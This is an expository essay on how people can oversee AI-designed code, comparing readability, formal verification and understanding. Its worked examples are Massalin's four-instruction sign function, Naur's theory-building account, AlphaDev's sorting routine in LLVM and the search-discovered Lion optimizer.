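# Readability, verification and understanding in the oversight of AI-designed AI

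## What it means to read, verify and understand a program

AI systems now design parts of other AI systems. They write code that trains new models and speed up the routines those models run on, and automatic searches have found new training rules. Oversight here means that the people responsible can accept, reject, correct and answer for what an AI system produces. Someone judging a piece of machine-designed code may be able to read it, may have a proof that it does what it should, or may know why it is written the way it is. Any of these can be true without the others, and proposals for regulating AI differ over which to require.

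The choice has become pressing because AI already writes most new code at leading laboratories. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was merging into its production codebase in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google the figure is 75 percent of new code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

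### Three definitions

A program is readable if a competent person can follow what each line of it does. Researchers who study programmers often use the word more loosely. In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) quote a standard definition of readability, "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". For them, readability is mostly about how easily a person can process the code's text and syntax, while comprehensibility also requires reasoning about what the code means and forming a mental model of how it behaves. They add that many studies use the two words interchangeably, which makes it easy to measure one and report the other.

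A program is verified if a machine-checked proof shows that it meets a specification for all allowed inputs. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to check the program against. Passing tests does not verify a program, however many tests there are.

A program is understood if someone can say why the design works, under what conditions it stops working, and how to change it safely. Much of this is knowing the design rationale, which is the reasons the program is designed as it is, including the alternatives those reasons rule out. Understanding depends on people as much as on code, so a company can lose its understanding of a program when two engineers resign, even though the code is unchanged and a proof about it is still valid.

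### A sign function in four instructions

Reading, verifying and understanding a program are different things, even when the program is very small. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a tool that finds the shortest sequence of machine instructions for a given function. The user supplies a short program in machine language. The tool then generates every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, runs each candidate on some inputs, and prints the first whose outputs match the original's. It is an early case of program search, the automatic generation and testing of many candidate programs. Cox's *Superoptimizer* (2008) attributes the tool's success to "sheer dumb luck", and the procedure indeed involves no reason why a candidate ought to work. Searching this way is slow, and on a 16 MHz computer the tool needed several hours to reach programs of twelve instructions.

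Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time turned it into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020, a processor of the 68000 family. Most programmers writing by hand would compare the number with zero and jump to one of several places in the code, which takes eight instructions, or six for a clever programmer. The superoptimizer found four, with no comparison and no jump:

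```
add.l   d0,d0
subx.l  d1,d1
negx.l  d0
addx.l  d1,d1
```

Here d0 and d1 are registers, storage places inside the processor that hold 32 bits each. The input starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1. The only other thing to know about is the carry, a single bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows the 32 bits or a subtraction has to borrow, and to 0 otherwise. (The 68000 family in fact keeps two such bits, a carry flag and an extend flag. Arithmetic instructions like these set both to the same value, and "carry" will do for either until the difference matters.)

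With that, each line is readable at once. The first adds d0 to itself. The second subtracts d1 and the carry from d1. The third replaces d0 by zero minus d0 minus the carry, and the fourth adds d1 and the carry to d1. Anyone can follow the program through by hand:

| After this line | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
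| subx.l d1,d1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx.l d0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

All three answers are right, but a reader who can fill in every cell of this table may still not know why doubling a number, negating it and adding up the leftovers produces its sign, or whether it will do so for other numbers. Massalin, who had seen many such programs, called the logic "really convoluted".

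### Testing and proof

Whether the program is correct for every input is a separate matter, and one can settle it without knowing why the program works.

Massalin checked candidate programs for the sign function by testing them. The tool ran each one on −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminated most of the wrong ones, and then on every whole number from −1024 to 1024. These 2,049 inputs are about one in two million of the 4,294,967,296 values a 32-bit register can hold. An earlier version of the tool covered all inputs by working out each program's output as a Boolean formula over the bits of the input and comparing the formulas term by term. It could check only about 40 programs a second, against 50,000 for the tests, which limited the search to three instructions. Massalin therefore dropped this method and inspected the programs that passed the tests by hand, and had yet to find an incorrect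 one.

That is a good record, but a small change to the sign function shows what such tests can miss. Changing the third line from negx.l d0 to neg.l d0, which subtracts d0 from zero and ignores the carry, produces a program that gives the right answer on all of Massalin's 2,049 inputs. It is also right on every other input except −2,147,483,648, the most negative number that fits in the register, for which it returns −2. A tester who drew a million inputs at random would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the exception. Experienced testers try extreme values and would have caught this error, but they try them because they already suspect errors there, and such tests can miss errors where nobody thought to look.

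A present-day computer could run the program on all four billion inputs in about a minute, but this would not cover an easily overlooked second input, the number already in d1 when the program starts. Trying every combination of the two registers at a billion runs a second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover every value of d1 in one line, because d1 minus d1 is always zero. Test results hold only for the cases that were run, whereas a proof is about an arbitrary input and so covers them all, including those no one would have thought to test.

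Proving a program correct requires a specification of what it should do. For the sign function, the specification might require that for every 32-bit signed number x in d0 at the start, d1 at the end holds 1 if x is greater than zero, −1 if x is less than zero, and 0 otherwise. A person or a program then writes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, which is a small program, accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker works without any insight into the subject, and it makes no difference whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof, or whether the proof is readable to humans.

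The checker cannot check a proof's trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. For these four instructions, the trusted base includes the proof checker, the tool that turns the text into machine code, the physical chip, and a formal description of what each instruction does, which someone has to copy correctly from Motorola's *M68000 Family Programmer's Reference Manual*. If that person gives neg and negx the same rule for the carry, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong program, even though every step of the proof is valid.

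The specification is also part of the trusted base, and errors in it tend to be of a more human kind. In the table, the program leaves 9 in d0 when the input is −5, and −10 when it is 5. The specification above has no clause about d0, so a program that destroys its input satisfies it. If the surrounding code needs the number again afterwards, it will go wrong even though the component has been verified. A much weaker specification, requiring only that d1 end up between −1 and 1, would admit a program that always answers 0. A specification is usually called vacuous when it is so weak that a program can satisfy it without doing what anybody wanted.

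### Why the four instructions work

The 68000 stores signed numbers in two's complement, a form in which the leading bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. Adding a number to itself shifts all its bits one place to the left and moves the leading bit into the carry. After the first line, the carry therefore holds the sign. The second line uses it to set d1 to −1 for a negative input and 0 for any other. The third line distinguishes positive numbers from zero by subtracting d0 from zero, which needs a borrow unless there is nothing to subtract. The carry is then 1 for every input except zero.

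Let s be 1 if the input is negative and 0 otherwise, and let n be 1 if the input is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The second line leaves −s in d1, the third leaves n in the carry, and the fourth doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives n − 2s. The result is 1 − 2 = −1 for a negative input, 0 for zero, and 1 for a positive input.

This explanation is nearly complete, but it leaves out the difference between negx and neg, which matters when the input is −2,147,483,648. The bits of that number are a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s, so doubling it leaves a register full of zeros. Plain neg would then subtract zero from zero without borrowing and clear the carry, as it would for an input of zero. Negx also subtracts the carry left by the second line, which is 1, so it borrows, the carry stays at 1, and the answer comes out as −1. (Motorola's *CPU32 Reference Manual*, for a closely related processor,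 gives the rule by which subx passes the carry on.)

Massalin explains the third line by saying that negx sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero, and a University of Arizona handout has nearly the same comment beside the instruction. This is true if "d0" means the original input. The more natural reading is that "d0" means the register's value when the third line begins, and then the explanation accurately describes neg but is wrong about negx for exactly one input, far outside the range that Massalin tested. The explanation is still a good one, and it taught many readers how the trick works. But someone inspecting the faulty program by hand with it in mind would quite likely have approved the program.

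A proof has the opposite weakness. A comparison of Boolean formulas would establish that the negx program is correct and that the neg program is not, and a programmer could hold both results without any idea how to adapt the code. Massalin gives a version for the Intel 8086 that takes only three instructions:

```
cwd
neg  ax
adc  dx,dx
```

The first instruction fills dx with copies of the sign bit of ax, so that dx becomes −1 or 0. The second is a plain neg, and the last doubles dx and adds the carry. Here neg is correct for every input because ax has not been doubled first, which would make the most negative number overflow to zero. Someone who understands both programs can explain why neg works on one processor and fails on the other, but someone who has only the two proofs might well copy the simpler instruction across.

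Small edits raise the same difficulty, because the code doesn't show which ones are safe. Suppose a maintainer inserts a move instruction, which copies data, between the first and second lines. Motorola specifies that move always clears the carry flag, so anyone who took Massalin's "carry" literally would expect the sign to be lost. The sign is preserved because subx reads the extend flag, which move doesn't change. An unrelated addition in the same place would overwrite both flags and make the result wrong.

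Understanding also carries over to other programs. Looking at the search's output, Massalin noticed that the same pair of operations, adding a register to itself and then subtracting it from itself with the carry, appeared again in the program the search found for absolute values, and proposed collecting such idioms for programmers to use. The search had produced the idiom at least twice, but no part of it detected the repetition.

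### Naur on what programmers know

The classic account of understanding in large programs is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), in which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build of how the program handles the problem at hand. He considered the program text and its documentation secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

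For programs, this means that the programmer has three abilities. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. They can justify why each part is the way it is, for instance by comparing it with alternatives. And when somebody wants the program to do something new, the programmer can see how that resembles what the program already does, and so fit the change to the existing design.

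Naur's leading example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. A team that Naur calls group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B was competent and highly motivated, and it had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Yet in several major cases, the extensions it proposed ignored facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in the documentation. Group B had instead designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and the resulting compiler was a success. Other programmers later took it over without group A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of group A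 found that the original structure was still visible but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

Group B had readable code, and its proposals might all have passed a correctness check. Naur points out that a programmer can usually make a given modification in many correct ways, some of which fit the design while others are patches stuck onto it. Checking the compiler's output against a specification would not distinguish the two kinds. The damage from a patch shows up later, when the next change is harder than it should have been.

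This evidence is thin. Naur offers two cases, the other being an industrial monitoring system of around 200,000 lines, and both come from personal experience or from people who were there. He gives no measurements and no comparison with teams that managed well from documents alone, though he fairly points out that advocates of programming methods had no controlled experiments to support them either. The cases make it plausible that good documentation can fail to pass on understanding. Naur's stronger claim, that rebuilding the theory of a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", rests on a philosophical argument that no set of rules can capture the similarities a programmer has to recognise. This claim looks false for very small programs. Nobody had a theory of the four-instruction sign function when the search printed it, and Massalin built one from the text. For programs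 of a few hundred thousand lines, the claim seems much closer to the truth, at least as a description of what people can practically do.

Naur also assumed that somebody had the theory to begin with. Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may go on running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Machine-written code may never have had such a team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now have Claude write roughly 90 percent of it and maintain that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The program may still be alive in Naur's sense, since a team can hold a theory in pieces and the AI system that wrote the code can answer questions about it.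 We can't tell from Naur's compiler case whether those answers could do what group A's advice did.

### Five questions for an overseer

How much this matters depends on what the overseer has to decide. A responsible person can ask five questions about AI-designed code, and the sign function is a first example of how they differ.

1. May it be accepted for its stated use? For the sign function a proof is close to a complete answer, provided the specification describes the use and the processor behaves as its manual describes. The overseer could accept the program without ever learning what the carry is for.

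2. What will it do outside the conditions checked? Massalin's tests stopped at 1024, and a proof for the 68000 has no bearing on the 8086. Every check has an edge of this kind, and it takes some knowledge of why the program works to guess what lies beyond it.

3. Can it be changed safely? Somebody will want to change it, if only to move it to a new machine. A new proof would expose a bad edit, so long as the specification still fits, but it would not suggest a good one, and as the compiler shows, a series of correct edits can still wear a design out.

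4. Does it do anything unwanted? The sign function overwrites its input. In four lines anyone can see that by reading. In a hundred thousand lines an unwanted effect may sit in a place no one reads, and a proof will exclude it only if the specification mentions it.

5. Who can answer for it? When the program fails, someone has to explain what happened, decide what to do and take responsibility. Naur thought that programmers should have a standing like that of engineers or lawyers for this reason. A search procedure cannot fill that position, and a person who signs off code on the strength of a certificate fills it only in part, since that person can show that a check took place but may have little to offer when the question is why the code did what it did.

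## AlphaDev's sorting routine: found by search, checked, then explained

AlphaDev, an AI system built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, found a new sorting routine by program search. In April 2022 the routine became part of the standard C++ library of LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and related tools. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) described AlphaDev fourteen months later in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. The routine puts three, four or five numbers in order. Programs that sort long lists first break them into short pieces, so small routines like this one run often. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day.

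### How AlphaDev searched

AlphaDev worked on the same kind of problem as Massalin's superoptimizer, but had a better way of choosing which programs to try. Mankowitz and colleagues framed the problem as a single-player game that starts with an empty program, to which the player adds one machine instruction per move. Three kinds of instruction are enough to sort a fixed number of items: one copies a value, one compares two values, and a conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a certain result. After each move, the game runs the program so far on a set of test inputs and rewards correct outputs and short or fast programs. A neural network, trained by an extension of the method DeepMind had used for chess and Go, proposes instructions and estimates how the game will end.

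Training took at most two days. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs for any routine, while the team's comparison random search examined as many as 31 trillion. The reward did not depend on whether anyone could explain why a program worked.

| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly four | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly five | 42 | 46 |
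| Up to three | 21 | 33 |
| Up to four | 37 | 66 |
| Up to five | 63 | 115 |

When the team rewarded measured speed instead of length, the routines for sorting up to three, four and five numbers took 4 to 6 percent less time than the human versions.

### Thirteen tests that nearly make a proof

AlphaDev's correctness test for sorting three numbers used 13 inputs. These are enough because the programs only copy and compare numbers, with no arithmetic or constants, so they must treat 300, −5, 20 as they treat 3, 1, 2. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and a program that handles all 13 handles all of the roughly 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs. The same 13 inputs would be a poor test of most programs, but here they make a much stronger test than Massalin's 2,049 values. The test still falls slightly short of verification as defined earlier, because a machine ran the cases but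 people supplied the argument that they suffice.

When the team moved on to longer lists, it found that this argument needs care. The number of orderings grows quickly, to 541 for five numbers and 545,835 for eight. A classical result called the zero-one principle says that if a network of compare-and-swap steps sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list. As sorting.cr.yp.to (2026) explains for programs built only from minima and maxima, this works because if every number that is at least 27, say, is replaced with 1 and the rest with 0, the ones end up exactly where the large numbers would. Eight numbers would then need only 256 tests.

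The principle is false for AlphaDev's instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues' supplement includes a 26-instruction program that sorts all sixteen lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Comparing and moving are separate instructions, so a program can compare two values and then move a third. The team proved a narrower theorem for programs in which every conditional move involves only values within the range of the two just compared, and restricted the search to such programs.

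### The missing copy

The standard way to sort three numbers takes three compare-and-swap steps. The first orders the numbers in the second and third positions, the next those in the first and third, and the last those in the first and second. Each step uses four instructions, one of which copies a value before the swap overwrites it. Three loads from memory and three stores bring the total to 18. AlphaDev's program has 17 because it omits one of the copies.

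Let A, B and C be the numbers after the first step, which ensures that B ≤ C. The remaining steps should output min(A, B, C), then max(min(A, C), B), then max(A, C). AlphaDev's version outputs min(A, B) in the first position. People at DeepMind analysed the program afterwards and worked out why it can leave out C. Because B ≤ C, min(A, B) always equals min(A, B, C).

AlphaDev's version omits a copy into the register that will hold the smallest number. The full version copies min(A, C) into that register, then replaces it with B if B is smaller. AlphaDev's version leaves A in the register and replaces it with B if B is no larger than min(A, C). This works because C is at least as large as B, so if B is larger than min(A, C), then min(A, C) must be A, which is already in the register.

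Take away the first step and the shortcut fails. With A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1:

| Position | Full version | Shortened version |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(3, 2, 1) = 1 | min(3, 2) = 2 |
| Second | max(min(3, 1), 2) = 2 | max(min(3, 1), 2) = 2 |
| Third | max(3, 1) = 3 | max(3, 1) = 3 |

The shortened routine outputs 2, 2, 3 and loses the 1, as it loses C whenever C is the smallest. This is worse than an ordinary sorting error. The full version only rearranges its inputs, so using it in the wrong place at worst returns the numbers in the wrong order. The shortened version's output may also look correct, because 2, 2, 3 is in ascending order and would satisfy a specification that required only that. A proper specification of sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

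Anyone who knows the instructions can read this fragment, and it is correct where it stands, but a programmer who uses it elsewhere as a general routine for sorting three numbers will lose data. Something similar happened within days of publication. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, translated the published fragment into working assembly code, ran it on 3, 1, 2 and got 2, 1, 3. Justine found the explanation in a comment in the LLVM library's version, according to which the function works "under the assumption that *__y and *__z are already ordered".

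That comment states a precondition, and obeying it would have prevented the mistake, even if the programmer didn't know the reason for it. If the precondition were written into a formal specification, a proof checker could also reject any use of the fragment where the programmer had not shown the two numbers to be in order. Knowing the reason helps a programmer decide what to do when the precondition doesn't hold and whether the shortcut might work elsewhere.

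### Into the library

Gelmi (2022) submitted the code to LLVM on 24 January 2022 as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, describing it as "generated using Reinforcement Learning". The reviewers received C++ that the DeepMind team had written by working backwards from AlphaDev's assembly code. Two days later, the reviewers commented on benchmarks, data types and style. O'Dwyer (2022) had "just glanced briefly" at the code, and Klauser (2022) had not yet looked closely at the logic. The review ran for another ten weeks before Klauser committed a much larger patch, which included changes to the library's sorting tests.

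On LLVM's own benchmarks, the new code cut sorting time by up to about 70 percent for five numbers and by roughly 1.7 percent for lists of more than 250,000, though it was about 1 percent slower for large lists of floating-point numbers on an Intel processor. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speedup to both the missing copy and the absence of branches. At a branch, a processor has to predict which instructions come next, and it loses time if the prediction is wrong. Later timings suggest that removing branches accounts for nearly all of the speedup. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, measured 27.7 milliseconds for an ordinary routine with branches, 6.7 for AlphaDev's, and 6.6 for a handwritten routine that the compiler had turned into 18 branch-free instructions.

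The library's maintainers have since changed the routine, and one change shows how awkward borrowed code can be to edit. In a copy of the file from 2025, LLVM's version also returns a yes-or-no value, which the calling code stores under the name `__swapped2`. The value is yes for every input that meets the precondition, even 1, 2, 3, where nothing needs to move. The routine makes two comparisons. A yes to the first means that numbers have to move, and a yes to the second means that they can stay. The added line negates both answers when it should have negated only the second. This looks like a harmless slip. The numbers still come out in order, so no test of the sorted output would reveal it, and a caller that uses the value to skip work will only skip less of it.

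### What other searches found

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and contains a loop, and the other has 15 and uses arithmetic and a small lookup table. The paper also gives a plain C++ version that compilers turn into 18 instructions. AlphaDev's program took 6 to 29 percent longer to run than this version, depending on the machine and compiler.

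The original claim, like the published fragment, was missing a condition. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 is the minimum if the program may use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves, which they presume is what DeepMind meant. They used a classical search with rules specific to sorting, on an ordinary computer. It found a routine for three numbers in about a tenth of a second, compared with about 6 minutes for AlphaDev, and one for five numbers in 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours. For four numbers, two weeks of exhaustive search showed that at least 20 instructions are necessary, not counting loads and stores. The eight loads and stores bring the total to 28, the length of the human benchmark, so AlphaDev could not have found a shorter routine.

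For three numbers Ullrich and Hack counted 5,602 programs of minimal length. They tested each on the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 and argued that this covers every input, since the order of equal numbers doesn't matter. This argument has a gap. Their example program begins by putting the smaller of a and c in a spare register, rdi, and the larger in rcx. One can replace those four instructions with these:

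```
cmp    rcx, rax
cmovl  rdi, rcx
cmovg  rdi, rax
cmovl  rcx, rax
```

At the start, rax holds a and rcx holds c. One conditional move fills the spare register if c is smaller and another fills it if c is larger, so the program still sorts all six orderings of three distinct numbers. If a and c are equal, neither move happens and the register keeps its old value. Given 2, 1, 2 and a leftover 0, the program outputs 0, 1, 2. Some of the 5,602 may therefore fail on lists with repeated numbers, though AlphaDev's 13 tests, which include ties, would detect these failures. The minimum lengths still hold, because if no shorter program passes the easier test, none can pass the full one.

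Claims that nothing shorter exists are hard to check by reading, but they can be held to a stricter standard than DeepMind's three-day enumeration, which readers had to take on trust. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) proves that a sorting network for 11 inputs needs 35 compare-and-swap steps. The search produced 93 gibibytes of data, far too much for anyone to read. A program whose own correctness has a machine-checked proof then verified a certificate made from that data.

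### A spanning tree algorithm from an AI model

AlphaDev produced code without an explanation, so people had to supply one. More recent AI systems can produce an argument along with the algorithm, which changes what people still need to do.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since 1995, algorithms that make random choices have solved it in time proportional to the number of links. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first algorithm to do so without randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers' own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

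Simplifying is good evidence of understanding, because a person has to know what a part of a proof does to remove it and keep the result. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person can simplify each step and still miss the overall idea.

The history of the problem also shows that people can prove an important fact about an algorithm they designed themselves without fully understanding it. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a readable algorithm with a proof that no deterministic method based on comparing costs could beat it by more than a constant factor, but for 24 years nobody knew how fast it was. If the new algorithm works by comparing costs, as the open problem required, then the 2002 algorithm must also run in linear time.

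*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another paper on spanning trees from the same month, explains the reasons for its design in its overview. Each machine builds a piece of the tree by repeatedly adding the shortest link to a new point, and stops when the piece's total length, or the next link, reaches a threshold. The threshold stops the machine before it could pick a link that the same procedure, run on all the points, would not have picked. Knowing this, a reader can tell which changes to the threshold are dangerous. The overview also explains why one tempting alternative, a fast way to identify the connected parts of an arbitrary forest, would contradict a standard conjecture.

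According to the overview, earlier uses of the same procedure motivated the method. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), on a different network problem, gives a fuller account of where its ideas came from, including the role of AI models. Before using AI, its author had proved a bound for complete graphs, in which every pair of points is linked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extended the result to all graphs with an argument that again had two cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work of translating the results into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Someone who already understands the special case is well placed to judge whether the general argument uses the same idea or a new one.

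### When a later explanation is only a plausible story

An explanation can count as understanding even if nobody had it in mind when the code was made, as long as it is true of the code. AlphaDev kept min(A, B) because the program scored well, but the program works because B ≤ C, and a maintainer needs the second explanation. Someone who explains code afterwards already knows the result, though, and may stop at the first account that fits.

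The best protection is to test the explanation on cases it wasn't made for. The account of the missing copy does well on this test, because it predicts exactly which inputs lose a number and also fits the routine for five numbers, which uses the shortcut three times in the library's version. Mankowitz and colleagues based that version on a program with 43 instructions, three fewer than the human benchmark. A maintainer can also tell from the account that certain steps in that routine can't be swapped, because one establishes the order that the next relies on. For another shortcut, in the routine for eight numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues give the necessary condition but say only that "one can show" it holds. That is enough to use the shortcut safely there, but it doesn't help much with changing the code around it.

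DeepMind's explanation of the speed is weaker. Mankowitz and colleagues say that shorter programs run faster, and length and running time were almost perfectly correlated among the programs for sorting three numbers that they timed. But Ullrich and Hack's programs for three numbers all have the same length, and the slowest took nearly twice as long as the fastest. Length is therefore a useful guide for a search but doesn't explain why a particular program is fast.

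Justine's diagnosis is true but does not explain the failure on 3, 1, 2. The fragment is a building block that relies on earlier steps, and the library does state the assumption that the second and third numbers are in order. In 3, 1, 2, however, they already are. Justine's translation reverses the comparisons, so it needs the second number to be at least as large as the third. It therefore fails on 3, 1, 2 and would have sorted 3, 2, 1 correctly, the opposite of what the library's comment suggests. Testing 3, 2, 1 as well would have exposed the mismatch, and three numbers have only 13 possible orderings, counting ties. Researchers later found a theory for the Lion optimizer, a rule for training neural networks that also came from program search, but that theory cannot be checked against such a short list of cases.

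## The Lion optimizer: a readable training rule with no specification to prove

Thirteen tests could nearly settle whether AlphaDev's sorting routine was right because sorting has an exact definition, which training a neural network lacks. A network's behaviour depends on its millions or billions of weights. At each training step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and calculates a gradient for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

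Lion is an optimizer that researchers at Google found by program search. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the search and reports that Google uses Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. Lion is six statements long, and anyone who can follow school algebra can read it.

### A search that began with AdamW

The search began with AdamW, the optimizer that most large models used at the time. For each weight, AdamW stores running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Every candidate was a short program with the same inputs and outputs as AdamW. Each statement in a program applied one of about 45 mathematical functions to variables or constants.

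The search kept 1,000 programs, all of which started as copies of AdamW. In each cycle it took two at random, copied the one with the better score, made a random change to the copy, and dropped the oldest program. The starting point mattered, because even the best of more than two million random programs the team scored was far worse than AdamW.

Scoring a program meant training a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. One task was to train a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Another was to train a two-layer language model. Both used batches of 64 examples. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

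The models that people wanted to train could be more than 10,000 times larger than those used in the search, and a program can keep improving on small tasks by exploiting their peculiarities. To check for this, the team measured performance on a task about 500 times larger. In half of 50 runs, performance on the larger task began to fall early in the search while the score on the small one kept rising. The team therefore tested promising programs in stages, and a program had to beat the baseline on a task about 10 times the original size before going on to one 100 times the size. This selects for programs that transfer to larger models, but it is still testing, and the largest models were much larger than those in the last test.

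### The rule

For each weight w with gradient g, Lion performs three calculations at every step:

```
c  =  β1·m + (1 − β1)·g
w  ←  w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)
m  ←  β2·m + (1 − β2)·g
```

Here m is the momentum, a running average of the weight's past gradients that starts at zero, and c is a temporary blend of the momentum and the current gradient. The constants β1 and β2, by default 0.9 and 0.99, set how much the past counts. The learning rate η sets the step size. The weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The sign function is the one from Massalin's example, with values 1, −1 and 0.

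Suppose two weights both start at 0.5, with gradients of 0.001 and 10, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 1:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 0.001 | 10 |
| Blend c | 0.0001 | 1 |
| sign(c) | 1 | 1 |
| Change in w | −0.00015 | −0.00015 |
| New w | 0.49985 | 0.49985 |
| New momentum m | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

Both weights move by the same amount, although the second gradient is 10,000 times the first. Plain gradient descent, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, would have moved the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first.

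AdamW would also move the two weights equally on the first step, because it divides each gradient by its own size. But if the second weight's gradient drops from 10 to 0.1 on the second step, AdamW at its usual settings moves that weight about two-thirds as far as before (leaving out weight decay), while Lion takes another full step. Lion also stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. For one image model, this cut the number of chips needed from 16 to 8.

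### What people took out of the program

The search produced a program with 21 statements. An automatic check removed those that had no effect on the output, leaving 12, and the team reduced these to six by hand. Some of the changes were algebraic. For example, the raw program divided a number by the square root of its square, which is a roundabout way of finding its sign and fails only at zero, where the division is undefined.

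Another substitution is less exact. The raw program updated its running average in two stages, with constants of 0.9 and 1.109. Chen, Liang and colleagues round the second to 1.1 and describe the pair as equivalent to a single β2 of about 0.99. The unrounded constants multiply to 0.998. A β2 of 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 gradients, while 0.998 averages over roughly the last 560, so the published rule has a much shorter memory than the program that came through the funnel. The team tested the published rule extensively, so its results stand, but a proof checker would have rejected a claim that the two programs are equivalent.

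The team removed two other statements because results were no worse without them. One of these limited the overall size of each step's gradient, which would have protected training from a single bad batch. Suppose a weight's gradient is steadily 1, so that its momentum is also 1, and one bad batch then gives a gradient of −1,000. Without the limit, the momentum falls to about −9, and Lion moves the weight in the wrong direction for roughly the next 220 steps. Many training programs limit gradients before passing them to the optimizer, which may be why the team saw no harm from removing the statement. A reader of the six remaining statements can't tell that the program once included this safeguard.

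### Why there was nothing useful to verify

One can prove that a piece of code computes Lion's formula, at least up to rounding. Such a proof would catch a mistake like swapping β1 and β2, which might otherwise go unnoticed because training would probably still work, only less well. But people use Lion because they hope it trains good models, and that goal has no formal specification.

A useful specification for Lion would have to cover the networks and data that people will want to use next year, and nobody can describe those precisely enough for a proof checker. Lion could not meet a specification that required it to beat other optimizers on every possible loss function. With a single weight w, a loss of w² and a fixed learning rate, Lion ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum in steps of fixed size, while plain gradient descent keeps getting closer to it. A much narrower specification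 might require 77 percent accuracy for one network, one dataset and one random seed, but running the training would settle that without a proof. Proposals to require formal proofs of safety face a similar problem in defining "safe".

People also disagree about what "better" means. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, a newer human-designed optimizer, on small language and image models. With equal data, Muon won all 20 paired comparisons of test loss. With equal training time, Muon led on images and AdamW led on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half the time. For a user who could try only one randomly chosen setting, the expected shortfall from the best result was 13.66 percent with Muon and 7.52 percent with AdamW. Anyone writing a specification would have to choose one of these measures, and that choice would determine which optimizer counted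 as better.

### The first explanations

When they introduced Lion, Chen, Liang and colleagues suggested that the sign operation adds noise to the updates, and that this noise helps the trained network on examples it has not seen. They had some evidence. An image model trained with Lion had a higher loss on its training data than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. When they added random noise to the finished weights, the loss rose to 1.37 for the Lion model and 3.74 for the AdamW model.

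These measurements fit the explanation but are a weak test of it. For example, Lion's advantage grew with larger batches, which give less noisy gradients. One can explain this by saying that Lion supplies noise that large batches lack, but one could also have explained a shrinking advantage by saying that the noise no longer mattered.

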